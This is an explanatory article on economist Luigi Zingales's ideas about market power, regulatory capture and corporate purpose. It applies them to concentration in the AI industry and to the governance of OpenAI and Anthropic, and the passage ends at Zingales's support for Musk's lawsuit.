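# Luigi Zingales on market power, concentration and governance in the AI industry

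## Who is Luigi Zingales, and why does he distrust large companies?

Luigi Zingales is an Italian-born economist at the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. He works on corporate finance, corporate governance (the rules by which owners and boards control a company) and the political influence of large firms. His central claim is that once a few companies hold enough economic power, they gain political power, which they use to protect their position. His ideas date from well before ChatGPT, and since the boardroom crisis at its maker, OpenAI, in November 2023, he has applied them to artificial intelligence. In an interview from that period, reissued in Chicago Booth Review's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* (2025), he called the industry "an oligopoly of a few people" (an oligopoly is a market that a few firms dominate).

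Zingales took his first degree at Bocconi University in Milan in 1987 and his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992, the year he joined the Chicago faculty, according to Chicago Booth's profile *Luigi Zingales*. He was president of the American Finance Association in 2014. Some of his best-known academic work, with his Chicago colleague Raghuram Rajan, is about where power inside a firm comes from. Later, with the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, he argued that companies should pursue everything their shareholders care about, not only market value. Italy shaped his politics. UChicago News (2020) reported his view that what you know matters far less there than whom you know and what you do for them, and that over the previous decade the United States had come to look more like the country he left.

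In July 2015 Zingales became director of the Stigler Center, which the economist George Stigler had founded at Chicago in 1977, and shifted its focus to how interest groups distort capitalism. The centre launched ProMarket, at first a political-economy blog, on 12 March 2016. More than 450 people wrote for it in its first four years, so an article there is not evidence of Zingales's own views. The centre also produced a report on digital platforms in 2019. He started his podcast, Capitalisn't, in 2018 with Kate Waldock, a finance professor at Georgetown University, as co-host. Waldock left in July 2020, and the journalist Bethany McLean replaced her and was still co-host in November 2026. Most of what Zingales has said about AI comes from conversations on this podcast and deserves less weight than his signed academic work.

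### Market power, concentration and capture

Market power is a firm's ability to set prices or terms that competition would not allow. The only petrol station in a remote village has some market power, while a station with nine competitors on the same road has almost none. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. Four firms with 25 per cent each give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000.

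High concentration does not prove market power. The economist Harold Demsetz argued that efficient firms grow, so a market may be concentrated and profitable simply because the best firms won. Zingales calls this a clever idea in *Antitrust-Isn't*, an episode of Capitalisn't, and credits it with changing minds at Chicago.

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the classic account, treats regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. The state can pay an industry subsidies, keep newcomers out, hold back substitutes or fix prices, and the industry can offer votes and money in return. A favourable rule brings a large gain to each firm in a small industry but takes only a few dollars from each consumer, who has no reason to read the rule, let alone organise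 against it. Stigler concluded that an industry generally acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit.

Many readers took this only as an argument for less regulation. But Stigler had written in 1952 that the government should break up very large companies, because otherwise it would have to regulate them heavily, which he thought worse. Zingales tells this story on the podcast, and his own position is close to the younger Stigler's. He fears capture and wants strong antitrust enforcement.

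### The Medici vicious circle

Zingales (2017) set out his theory most fully in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He began by asking why economists had left politics out of their account of companies.

In the standard theory, a firm is a bundle of contracts between owners, workers, suppliers and customers, all of whom can go elsewhere. A company that overcharges loses its customers to a rival, and one that wastes money attracts a raider who buys and fixes it. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz wrote in 1972 that such a firm has "no power of fiat". It also has no reason to seek political power, since competition would soon erode whatever it gained.

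That picture fails when contracts leave things open. Before signing a contract for a custom-built machine, a buyer can choose among many manufacturers. Once work has begun, no other buyer wants the machine as much and no other manufacturer can finish it as cheaply, so the two sides have to bargain over whatever the contract did not cover. The outcome depends on who owns the half-built machine, how long each side can wait and how well the courts work. Sanford Grossman and Hart built their 1986 theory of ownership around the "residual right of control", the right to decide what a contract leaves open. So firms do have power, but this theory still assumes that somebody outside them has set the rules and enforces them.

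Zingales himself adds that laws and regulations are incomplete too. Because they do not specify in advance who gets every gain, firms can press legislators, regulators and judges for a larger share. Market power makes a firm better at this. Cash bribes are illegal and fairly rare in the United States, so firms commonly rely on the unspoken promise of a future job, which has value only if the firm survives to keep it. Zingales observes that at the peak of the financial crisis, JPMorgan Chase's offers were credible, while Citigroup's were not very credible.

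Market power also gives a firm more reason to seek political influence. A hostile government may target large, protected profits, especially when they come from being first in a market, because the state can take those profits with little damage to the economy. Once the firm has political allies, it can use them to block competitors. This increases its market power, which gives it more means and more reason to seek further influence.

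He named this loop the Medici vicious circle, after the family that came to rule Florence. The family's supposed motto was "Money to get power. Power to protect money", though he notes that none of the books quoting it gives an original source. He does not object to temporary market power, because the hope of gaining it drives much innovation. For example, the video rental chain Blockbuster's network of shops was a formidable barrier to entry (an obstacle that new firms face and established ones do not) until the internet made the shops pointless. He worries when a company puts its effort into lobbying instead of innovating.

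His longest historical case is the East India Company. In 1600 it received a fifteen-year monopoly on trade, the last part of which, the tea trade, it kept until 1833. After Parliament chartered a rival, some of the company's stockholders bought into it and forced a merger. The company also lent the Treasury £3.2 million and paid bribes to have its monopoly repeatedly extended. By 1764 it effectively ruled Bengal, where it monopolised the grain trade and raised the land tax after the drought of 1769. Zingales says the famine that followed killed more than ten million people, one in three Bengalis.

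Zingales's American example is the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, when the winner in railways, oil or steel earned far more than the runner-up. He compares the temptation to buy politicians with the temptation to dope in sport. Legal campaign spending as a share of the economy peaked at the end of that century. The circle then broke as Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened antitrust law in 1914 and split commercial from investment banks in 1933.

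Zingales finds it telling how that last restriction ended. In 1998 the bank Citicorp and the insurer Travelers agreed to form Citigroup, although the law forbade the merger. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin worked to persuade fellow Democrats to change the law. He left office in July 1999, the day after the House passed its version by 343 votes to 86. Three months later Citigroup hired him at $15 million a year, with no operating responsibility.

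### Size, and the conditions that matter

The article opens with an often-repeated comparison from a 2015 list by the advocacy group Global Justice Now, in which 69 of the 100 largest entities by revenue were companies and the rest were governments. Ten companies were in the top thirty, each with more revenue than the government of Switzerland, Norway or Russia. The comparison makes the companies look bigger than they are, because a supermarket's sales include what it must pay its suppliers, while a government can spend most of what it collects.

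Zingales cites evidence that more than 75 per cent of US industries became more concentrated over two decades, and that the Herfindahl index of concentration rose by over 50 per cent on average. The rate at which new firms appeared fell from 14 per cent a year in the late 1980s to under 10 per cent in 2014. Simcha Barkai, then a Chicago doctoral student, estimated that pure profits, after the cost of labour and capital, grew from 2 per cent of GDP in 1984 to 16 per cent in 2014. The causes Zingales suggests are weaker antitrust enforcement, network effects (a service gains value as more people use it) and information goods, which cost a lot to create and little to copy. He adds that data from Facebook and Instagram are probably worth more together than apart. The article does not deal with AI companies, though their industry also has high fixed costs and pooled data.

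Whether economic power becomes political power depends, in his account, on a country's institutions:

- the main source of political power, which may be armed force or elections
- the independence of the media from both government and corporate owners
- the rules on campaign money
- the independence of prosecutors and judges
- the prevailing ideology, including how much voters mind being ruled by business interests

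A company also gains influence more easily if it will clearly survive, employs most of the specialists in some field, and shapes its public image through jobs, data, advertising or research grants. It helps to present self-interest as a noble cause, as the mortgage company Fannie Mae did with the ideal that every American should be able to buy a house. A company can have this influence without charging high prices. The main employer in a town, for example, has political weight even if it sells in a fiercely competitive market. Zingales made the same argument in December 2025 against the writer Matthew Yglesias, who objected that the antitrust movement ignores economic trade-offs and treats competition law as a cure for every grievance. According to ECGI's *Why Matthew Yglesias Is Skeptical of Anti-Monopoly Policies*, Zingales replied that consolidated industries can capture their regulators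 even where their prices stay efficient, and gave banking and tobacco as precedents.

His ideal is a "goldilocks" balance, in which the state is strong enough to enforce property rights but not so strong that it seizes what firms earn. A critic at the American Institute for Economic Research complains that he overlooks the possibility of a government controlling companies while leaving them formally private. This is only half fair. In the article, Zingales describes regimes, such as Suharto's Indonesia, in which rulers hand out business as patronage, and he warns that a state can expropriate a firm without taking formal title. But his worry about the United States is almost entirely that companies will gain power over the government.

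### Pro-market and pro-business

Zingales distrusts large companies but does not oppose capitalism. In *Saving Capitalism from the Capitalists* (2003), he and Rajan argued that established businesses are among the most dangerous enemies of free markets. Open financial markets let newcomers with good ideas but no connections borrow money, which incumbents would prefer to prevent. *A Capitalism for the People* (2012) developed this argument into a distinction between pro-business and pro-market policies. Pro-business policies, such as subsidies, tariffs and bailouts, raise the profits of existing firms. Pro-market policies let anyone compete, including firms not yet founded, and may well cost incumbents money.

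When ProMarket began, Zingales wrote that "Business has very powerful lobbies; competitive markets do not." Everyone gains a little from competition, but nobody gains enough to pay for its defence. He therefore accepts that markets may need government regulation to stay free. A Chicago economist can consistently hold this view because being pro-market is different from being pro-business. His 2017 remedies include antitrust enforcement, limits on the revolving door between government and industry, and independent media, but he ranks public awareness above them all.

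### Why do companies spend so little on politics?

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why firms spend so little on political favours if the favours are worth so much. Google, for example, spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02% of its $80 billion revenue. One natural explanation is that the money buys little, and large companies do lose political fights. They lost to the reformers of the Progressive Era and the New Deal, and in 2016 Donald Trump won the presidency without the endorsement of any of the hundred largest US corporations.

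Zingales answers that companies seek influence on particular issues rather than in partisan contests, so they want friends in both parties. The public is so badly organised on those issues that a small effort is enough. He also compares corporate influence with the Mafia's, which nobody would measure by the bribes it pays. A successful boss seldom has to use violence, and a company seldom has to shut a former official out of the business world, because the official has seen the risk in advance. This may be true, but it is hard to test, because frequent punishment would be taken as a sign of corporate power and rare punishment as a sign of even greater power.

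His better suggestion is to judge corporate power by results. He cites a finding by Thomas Lambert that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. Later events have weakened his two most vivid examples. The first was copyright, which he said Congress extended whenever Disney's rights in Mickey Mouse were about to expire. Congress did not extend it again after 1998, and the first Mickey Mouse films entered the public domain in 2024. The second was Google. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concluded that the company had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search, but the commissioners voted unanimously to drop the case. Zingales wondered about the 427 visits that people from Google and associated entities paid to the White House between January 2009 and October 2015. The FTC closed the case in January 2013, so many of those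 visits may have come too late to affect the decision. The Justice Department sued Google over search in 2020 and won in 2024, which suggests that the FTC staff had a point and that the company's protection had limits.

In a later paper, Zingales and the legal scholars Filippo Lancieri and Eric Posner judge antitrust as a whole by its results. Zingales reports in *Antitrust-Isn't* that the Justice Department brought 221 cases over monopolisation and related practices between 1955 and 1979 and 22 between 1980 and 1997, a fall from about nine a year to just over one. The three scholars searched party platforms and presidential speeches for a public mandate for this decline and found none, while Americans' trust in large corporations was falling. They blame special interests, and point to a 1971 memorandum in which the lawyer Lewis Powell urged the US Chamber of Commerce to seek influence over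 universities, Congress and the Supreme Court. One cannot tell from the lack of a mandate who caused the decline, and judges may simply have found Demsetz persuasive. Zingales replies that economists had successfully challenged the new doctrine by the mid-1980s, but the courts largely went on applying it, to the great benefit of big business.

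## Do a few companies control AI, and can newcomers still enter?

The doctrine that the courts kept applying came largely from Zingales's own university. In the 1960s American judges treated concentration as harmful in itself, and once stopped two Los Angeles supermarket businesses from merging because together they would have had 7.5 per cent of the market. Zingales described the reaction against this approach in a 2023 episode of Capitalisn't. Aaron Director, an economist at Chicago's law school, taught antitrust alongside a professor who had enforced it in Washington, and ridiculed one case after another. In the 1970s the legal scholar Robert Bork proposed the consumer welfare standard as a replacement. It holds that antitrust law should judge a company's conduct by its effect on consumers, in practice mostly through prices and output.

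The phrase "consumer welfare" is less clear than it sounds. Suppose a bottle of perfume costs $20 to make, sells for $100 and is worth $200 to the buyer. The buyer gains $100 and the maker $80. If the price rises to $150 and the buyer still buys, $50 moves from buyer to maker and the total gain stays at $180. The increase is harmful if only the consumer's gain counts, but not if the total does. Zingales says that Bork kept switching between such meanings. This pleased people who wanted low prices and left economists free to defend almost anything as efficient. Frank Easterbrook, a judge and one of the tradition's main defenders, sees no difficulty. In ProMarket's *A Conversation with Judges Frank Easterbrook and Diane Wood* (2023), he treated the phrase as shorthand for avoiding the deadweight loss of monopoly, which comes from purchases that people would make at a competitive price but not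 at the monopolist's.

The Chicago school tolerates large companies mainly because it trusts newcomers to enter their markets. High profits attract newcomers, and a company that newcomers can easily undercut has little market power to abuse. Wood recalled an opinion in which Richard Posner, another judge of the Chicago school, pointed out that courts can dispose of many cases because the companies involved have almost no market power.

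Easterbrook also argued that a court's mistake can last longer when it bans a harmless practice than when it leaves a monopoly alone. Competitors eventually wear down a monopoly, as SpaceX did after the US government encouraged its two main rocket suppliers to combine and launch prices soared, but a precedent against a harmless practice may stand for most of a century. Wood replied that Kodak had also charged monopoly prices for film for about a century, until digital cameras arrived.

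They also disagreed about how many competitors a market needs. Easterbrook remembered a saying from the Chicago workshops he joined in 1979, that the only numbers that matter are "1, 2, 3, and every other number", meaning that four firms compete effectively but three is risky. Wood thought the safe number might be seven. She said that antitrust law had never dealt well with oligopolies, because three firms can follow one another's prices without agreeing on them.

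Founders may hope that Google will buy their companies, even though few expect to displace it. That hope attracts venture capitalists, who invest in young companies. A government ban on such acquisitions would remove part of the reward for inventing something.

### Zingales's break with Chicago over Big Tech

Zingales accepts much of this history. In Chicago Booth's *If Big Tech Is a Problem, What's the Solution?*, he called the antitrust policy of the 1960s "a mess" and said the Chicago approach won partly because it was logical and simple. But he thinks the Chicago approach lasted too long. In a September 2019 letter to a US Senate subcommittee, printed by ProMarket, he said he thinks entry has largely stopped working around platforms such as Google and Facebook. Google had bought at least 175 companies in ten years and Facebook at least 70, mostly without any review. A newcomer needs a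 large base of users or comparable scale, and can get neither quickly. He wanted dominant platforms to prove that a purchase would not harm competition, and to let rivals' customers reach their networks (interoperability). He did not ask for a ban on acquisitions and, according to Fortune (2019), did not want to break the companies up.

He also wants antitrust authorities to consider a wider range of effects. If two cement makers merge and become better at lobbying over import rules, he thinks the authority reviewing the merger should take that into account. The economist Carl Shapiro, who favours active enforcement, told him that lobbying is a matter for other laws.

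Sam Peltzman, who ran the Stigler Center after Stigler's death, told the University of Chicago Magazine (*Market values*) that the centre's proposed digital regulator was the wrong tool for "nonexistent problems". The economist Tyler Cowen warned that such an agency would itself be a barrier to entry. Dennis Carlton, a colleague of Zingales at Booth, argues that a policy that pursues every desirable goal offers no guidance when the goals conflict, and can become a political weapon. Muris and Nuechterlein deny that Chicago scholars shared any agenda against enforcement. They say the school's members shared only a commitment to consumers' interests and rigorous economics.

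Hovenkamp (2026), a law professor at Cornell, challenges the political argument. A less concentrated industry might have just as much influence, because small firms can pool their lobbying through trade associations and the US Constitution protects their right to do so. This is a serious objection to the Medici vicious circle. But a giant company can do some things that a trade association cannot easily do, such as make the unspoken job offers that Zingales described in 2017.

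### The kill zone

*Kill Zone* (2020), which Zingales wrote with Sai Krishna Kamepalli and Rajan, is his most careful attack on the idea that acquisitions encourage entry. The title is venture capitalists' term for the area of business around a dominant platform in which they avoid funding start-ups. The puzzle is why they avoid it if the platform pays so much for the start-ups it buys.

The answer starts with the first people to try a new product, whom the authors call "techies". They care about quality, but they learn each product thoroughly, so switching costs them time. Let *q* be the improvement they expect from the new platform in each period, and *s* the cost of switching, which differs from person to person. If the newcomer will stay independent for *m* periods after the first, a techie switches when

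(1 + *m*) × *q* > *s*

Suppose the improvement is worth 1 per period and switching costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. If the techies expect the newcomer to stay independent for five periods, the half with costs below 5 will switch. If they expect the incumbent to buy it after one period, only the tenth with costs below 1 will switch. The others will wait, because after a merger the incumbent will build the improvement into the product they already use.

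Ordinary customers judge the newcomer partly by how many techies have moved to it, and network effects also draw them to the larger platform, so fewer early users mean fewer users altogether. A start-up that refuses an offer must survive alone, so one with few users has to accept a lower price. Venture capitalists foresee the low price and do not invest. The founder cannot solve the problem by promising never to sell. Nobody would believe the promise, because a monopolist earns more than two competitors combined, so both sides would gain from a deal later.

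The result depends on the incumbent having most of the bargaining power. If several large companies were bidding, the prospect of a sale could still attract investment. The platforms in the model are also free, so a newcomer cannot attract users with a lower price. The authors still do not recommend a complete ban on mergers, because a merger gives all users the better technology on a single network. They prefer interoperability, which would let a newcomer's users benefit from the incumbent's network from the start.

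In their February 2021 revision, Zingales and colleagues studied the nine software companies that Google and Facebook had bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2018, seven of them bought by Google. They tracked early-stage investment in similar start-ups, as a share of all venture investment in software, from three years before each purchase to three years after it. After a purchase, the amount invested fell by over 40 per cent and the number of deals by over 20 per cent. They compared this with 178 other software acquisitions above the same price. In the 2020 version, investment rose by over 40 per cent after those acquisitions. In the revision's regressions, it fell after them too, but only about a third as much as after Google's and Facebook's.

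Nine purchases is a very small sample. Relative investment was also declining before them, so Google and Facebook may have been buying into fields that were already past their peak. Or the similar start-ups may have existed only to be bought, and lost their likely buyer once Google had chosen a different start-up. To check this, the authors repeated the test on start-ups that were similar, but not too similar, to the target and found much the same fall. They still thought it premature to base antitrust policy on the results.

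Studies with more data disagree about how Big Tech acquisitions affect venture investment. Bauer and Prado, in *Big-Tech Acquisitions and Venture Capital Funding for Start-ups*, summarise their 2022 work on 32,367 venture deals and 392 acquisitions by Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft between 2010 and 2020. In the United States, deals in the same segment rose by 21.1 per cent after an acquisition, and funding rose by 30.7 per cent. When they compared these segments with closely matched ones, the American gain was clear only after the first acquisition, and gains typically faded within a few quarters. They found no systematic kill zone. Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2024) also report a positive effect, about the same for Big Tech as for other large buyers. But Gugler, Szücs and Wohak (2023), in *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation*, found a clear negative effect on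 investment across several hundred purchases by the same five companies.

The findings may differ partly because the studies cover different acquisitions and time windows. Investors can take a small acquisition as a sign that a field is promising, and investment may jump for a few quarters even if it is lower three years later. On this evidence, a kill zone may exist around some very large acquisitions, but it is not a general rule.

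The mechanism also fits AI models badly. The paper predates ChatGPT and deals with platforms funded by advertising. Chatbot users can switch quickly, and software developers can often send the same request to a different model after modest changes. In the formula, *s*, the difficulty of switching, is then close to zero, so almost everyone tries a better model even if they expect a larger company to buy its maker soon. A chatbot also doesn't become much more useful when a user's friends adopt it, and a newcomer can undercut companies that charge for their models. The kill zone would matter more if switching became harder, for example once businesses had connected AI agents to their internal systems. It may already matter for start-ups that build products on another company's model, since the supplier can copy a successful feature. In the 2020 paper, the problem gets worse when incumbents can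 copy freely, because hardly anyone then switches.

### A free-for-all or an oligopoly?

If users can switch easily, entry depends mostly on what it costs to build a good model. Zingales argued about this with Sendhil Mullainathan, then a colleague at Chicago Booth, in *Who Controls AI?*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't released on 21 December 2023, a month after the OpenAI board crisis.

Zingales granted that OpenAI was not a monopolist. But he said that in a perfectly competitive market, it would not have needed $13 billion from Microsoft, and it could have hired other people when most of its staff threatened to leave. He concluded that AI was an oligopoly whose few members had far too much influence over the future.

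Mullainathan called the market a "free-for-all". He suggested that training a language model could cost anywhere from $100,000 to $50 million, said that even $50 million was not a lot of money, and expected the cost to keep falling. He thought open models, which anyone can download and run, were closer to ChatGPT than they looked, because OpenAI had done a lot of extra work to make its product appeal to the average user. He also suspected that the leading companies had a financial interest in seeming to be the only ones that mattered. He thought the best argument for an oligopoly was that OpenAI had training data that others could not get.

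Neither case was decisive. Hardly any industry is perfectly competitive, so a market can fall short of that standard without being an oligopoly. The $13 billion shows that fixed costs were high. The staff revolt shows that good researchers were scarce, which gave power to the researchers at least as much as to the company. Zingales also passed on Hart's remark that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the 600 people who threatened to leave OpenAI were free to go. Zingales saw this as a problem for governing the company, but it weakens his case because it also makes entry easier, since departing staff take their know-how with them. Mullainathan relied on the falling cost of doing what OpenAI had done a year earlier, but that cost can drop quickly while the cost of staying in front rises.

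Eric Posner, Richard's son and Zingales's co-author on the decline of antitrust, took the oligopoly view further at about the same time. In *The AI Octopus*, a column reprinted in the newspaper The Bhutanese, he also examined the companies that supply the model makers. Nvidia made most of the chips needed for AI, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing. These three cloud companies were also investing in start-ups that might have challenged them: Microsoft in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon in Anthropic. If Posner is right, a newcomer that builds its own model may still have to rent computers from a competitor.

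By the time Zingales reissued the interview with a new discussion on 18 February 2025, he thought Mullainathan had won. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just announced that its model matched OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost, and American technology shares had plunged. In the Chicago Booth Review transcript, Zingales told McLean "I was wrong," referring mainly to barriers to entry. He also pointed to Mistral, a French company that, as he understood it, had used OpenAI's model to train its own. By contrast, Microsoft's Bing had never come close to copying Google's search engine.

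McLean was less sure, because if DeepSeek and Mistral depended on OpenAI's advances, they might keep catching up without ever overtaking it. Zingales answered that even this would matter a great deal, because it would still make entry much easier, and if a government regulated its own AI companies, others would soon appear abroad. McLean added that a cheaper model one step behind would change prices across the industry, and Zingales agreed.

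McLean then asked why the big technology companies had just announced capital spending budgets twice as large as the market expected, if DeepSeek had shown that good models could be cheap. Zingales suggested that as competitors get closer, each company spends more to stay ahead, partly for fear of losing the profits it already has. McLean replied that much of the money might be for using AI and not for building models, in which case cheaper models should have reduced the spending. Zingales's explanation is plausible, but this kind of rivalry does not keep a market open, because each round of spending raises the amount of money a newcomer needs.

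### The AI market in late 2026

Korinek and Vipra (2025) argue in *Concentrating intelligence* that intense competition can coexist with a drift towards concentration. The main inputs to a large AI model are computing power, data and talent, and much of the cost comes before the first customer arrives. If a model costs $1 billion to train, for example, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $100. Large companies also benefit because one general model can serve many different uses. Korinek and Vipra therefore see fierce competition among the leaders now and possible natural monopolies later, where one company could supply the whole market more cheaply than two.

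By December 2026 this had not produced a monopoly. The strongest public models came from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier another Google model, then open only to selected users, had taken first place. The companies also compete on price. Neon matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task.

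The best open models are Chinese and trail the frontier by some months. Mullainathan was right that last year's abilities would become cheap and widely available. McLean's doubt has also held up, because the followers have stayed close but haven't taken the lead. Zingales's 2023 description now fits the frontier better than his 2025 concession does.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to $740 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to figures that Fortune reported in October. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, by Tom's Hardware's count. The money pays for much more than training models, but the totals are far above Mullainathan's $50 million.

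Much of it goes to Nvidia. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the company had taken in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93 per cent of it from data centres, and made a net profit of $65.3 billion. A company can hardly keep more than half its revenue as profit for long if its customers have good alternatives, though Demsetz might have said that Nvidia simply makes the best chips.

Anthropic is the best example of successful entry. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and five years later it was at the front of the industry. But it relied on billions from Google and Amazon, one of which also competes with it directly. Such partnerships complicate a rule that Zingales supported in 2023, again following Hart, that companies wanting to merge should have to prove that a contract would not give them the same benefits. He argued that companies can obtain almost any benefit of a merger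 by contract. Microsoft, for example, partnered with OpenAI without buying it, but Posner feared that it might have gained partial control anyway.

The market looks more or less concentrated depending on what a customer needs. A company that wants the best available coding agent has three main suppliers. Easterbrook called that number risky, and Wood thought it was already too few. A company that only wants to summarise documents may do just as well with an open model from last spring, which it can run on its own computers.

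## Can an AI company be held to a purpose other than profit?

In the interview in which he called AI an oligopoly, Zingales told Mullainathan that liability rules could deal with particular harms but could not direct the technology's future. He thought society needed better governance of the companies themselves to do that, according to the Chicago Booth Review transcript. He and Oliver Hart had already written about the purpose of companies, though not with AI in mind.

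### Shareholder welfare

Milton Friedman gave the best-known answer in 1970. He wrote that an executive works for the company's owners and should do what they want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. On this view, owners who also want a cleaner river can donate their dividends to a charity or vote for politicians who will regulate polluters.

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree that a company should serve its shareholders, but deny that shareholders want only money. They ask why a person who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage would not want a company to do the same. They use "shareholder welfare" to mean everything that shareholders care about, including social and ethical aims.

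Friedman's division of labour works for charity, because shareholders can give away a dividend as easily as the company can give away its profit. It works badly when the same activity produces both the profit and the harm. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. A shareholder who donates the profits to a gun-control campaign will probably prevent fewer deaths than Walmart could by not selling the magazines. The deaths are an externality, a harm to people outside the transaction. Hart and Zingales doubt that governments will regulate such harms well, so they want shareholders to vote on the broad outlines of company policy.

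Neither this paper nor its sequel, *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales 2022), discusses AI, but the argument is easy to extend. If a company releases a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers, its shareholders cannot undo the damage by giving their dividends to hospitals.

A hypothetical example illustrates the 2022 version of the model. A policy would earn a company 100 and harm outsiders by 150. The company has 100 equal shareholders, who each give other people's gains and losses a tenth of the weight of their own. A shareholder with the deciding vote gives up 1 by voting no. That vote spares outsiders 150 and costs the other shareholders 99, a net gain to others of 51. The shareholder values that gain at 5.1, which is more than the 1 given up, and so votes no.

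In general, let *s* be the fraction of the company that a shareholder owns, *w* the weight given to others, *P* the profit and *H* the harm. The shareholder votes no when

*w* × (*H* − (1 − *s*) × *P*) > *s* × *P*

In the example, any weight above about 0.02 is enough. As holdings shrink, the personal sacrifice approaches zero, so even people who care only slightly about others will vote against almost any policy that does more harm than it earns in profit.

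This encouraging result depends on how one models conscience. In the 2017 paper, a shareholder who owned 1 per cent of a company felt responsible for only 1 per cent of the harm. The shareholder in the example would then vote for the harmful policy, because a no vote requires a weight above 100/150, or two-thirds. If real investors think this way, the case for shareholder voting is much weaker.

### Amoral drift

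Now suppose a bidder who cares only about money wants to buy the same company and adopt the harmful policy. The bidder offers each shareholder 0.9 more than their shares are worth today, and will force out anyone who refuses, paying them only today's price. Each shareholder thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that their decision will settle the outcome. Each therefore weighs the harm from selling at about 0.05 instead of 5.1, which is less than the 0.9 gain. All 100 shareholders sell, even though they would all have voted against the policy.

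Nobody makes the opposite bid, because a buyer would have to pay full price for the harmful company and then lose 100 by cleaning it up. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency to slide towards maximising profit "amoral drift".

They did not claim that takeovers still caused most of the drift in the United States. Court decisions had made it hard to force out reluctant shareholders cheaply, and poison pills, a takeover defence, in effect require a bidder to win a vote. They thought some drift remained because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise share value. The takeover model does not prove this claim about what people in business believe.

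Hart and Zingales reviewed the tools a founder can use to try to resist the drift. Shares with extra votes keep the founder in charge but create other governance problems. A mission written into the charter is hard to enforce. A board that chooses its own successors works for charities, but in a business it can protect incompetent managers. A charitable foundation can also own a large block of shares, as the Carlsberg Foundation does. Hart and Zingales prefer voting, because a majority can use it to move a company in either direction. OpenAI and Anthropic later used almost all of these tools except voting.

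### Objections to shareholder voting

Shareholders may disagree about what counts as harm. Hart and Zingales give the example of an abortion pill, whose wide distribution some investors would regard as a great benefit and others as a sin. They argue that no policy is neutral, because maximising profit also imposes some shareholders' preferences on the rest. They concede that market value might still be the best practical goal if shareholders disagree enough. Mullainathan made a similar point about AI in the 2023 interview, saying that people at least agree on what profit is. Zingales answered that people agree much more about grave harms. In his view, Facebook gave no weight at all to the harm to teenage girls' mental health or to persecuted minorities in Myanmar, rather than misjudging a difficult trade-off.

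Votes also depend on wealth. A person with 1,000 shares has a thousand times as many votes as a person with one, and people who own none have no vote, even if the harm falls on them. Neither paper answers this objection directly, and it is a problem even within their model, because the people with the most votes also have the most to lose from using them well. An investor who owned 40 per cent of the company in the example would lose 40 by voting no, and would do so only with a weight above 0.44.

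Most investors own shares through funds, whose managers vote on their behalf, usually for higher returns. Hart and Zingales suggest that funds could pass votes on to large clients, as BlackRock had begun to do, or let savers choose among ready-made voting policies. A fund could also announce its policy in advance, such as supporting any proposal that cuts carbon emissions for less than $100 a ton. They respond to the worry that proposals would overwhelm managers by noting that companies in the S&P 500 index received 2,410 on social and environmental matters between 2010 and 2019, less than half a proposal per company per year.

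### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI relied on a nonprofit board, rather than shareholders, to protect its purpose. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, and its charter says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to attract investors and capped the earliest investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation.

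On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, so the episode was not a simple contest between safety and profit.

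Zingales took the OpenAI crisis as a lesson in humility. OpenAI had "the best idea", a board whose legal duty was to humanity, and then behaved very differently. Hart had told him that the crisis could have gone another way in Washington state, where the staff would have been less free to join a competitor than in California. That freedom does not explain why they wanted to leave.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, offers an explanation by applying the theory of amoral drift to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Zingales himself did not do. Both companies had protected their boards from ordinary shareholders, but had given employees and suppliers a large stake in future profits. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". They want profit as shareholders do, and can also cripple the company by withdrawing. The value of OpenAI employees'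 shares was rising fast. One sale valued the company at $29 billion, and another, in February 2024, at $80 billion. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman once said that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company.

The chapter presents its account of the crisis as partly speculative. It also changes the theory substantially. In Hart and Zingales's theory, shareholders sell because none of them feels responsible, whereas OpenAI's employees acted together and in public, knowing they could decide the outcome. Some employees may simply have thought the board was wrong.

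Another weakness is that a company's charter does not bind people who leave. According to Matteo Gatti's review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argued that by hiring Altman and his team, Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders.

### "Why Musk Is Right About OpenAI"

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, sued the company and Altman in February 2024, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable mission. Zingales supported the suit in *Why Musk Is Right About OpenAI*, his one signed article on the company. He wrote as an economist and left the legal merits to lawyers.

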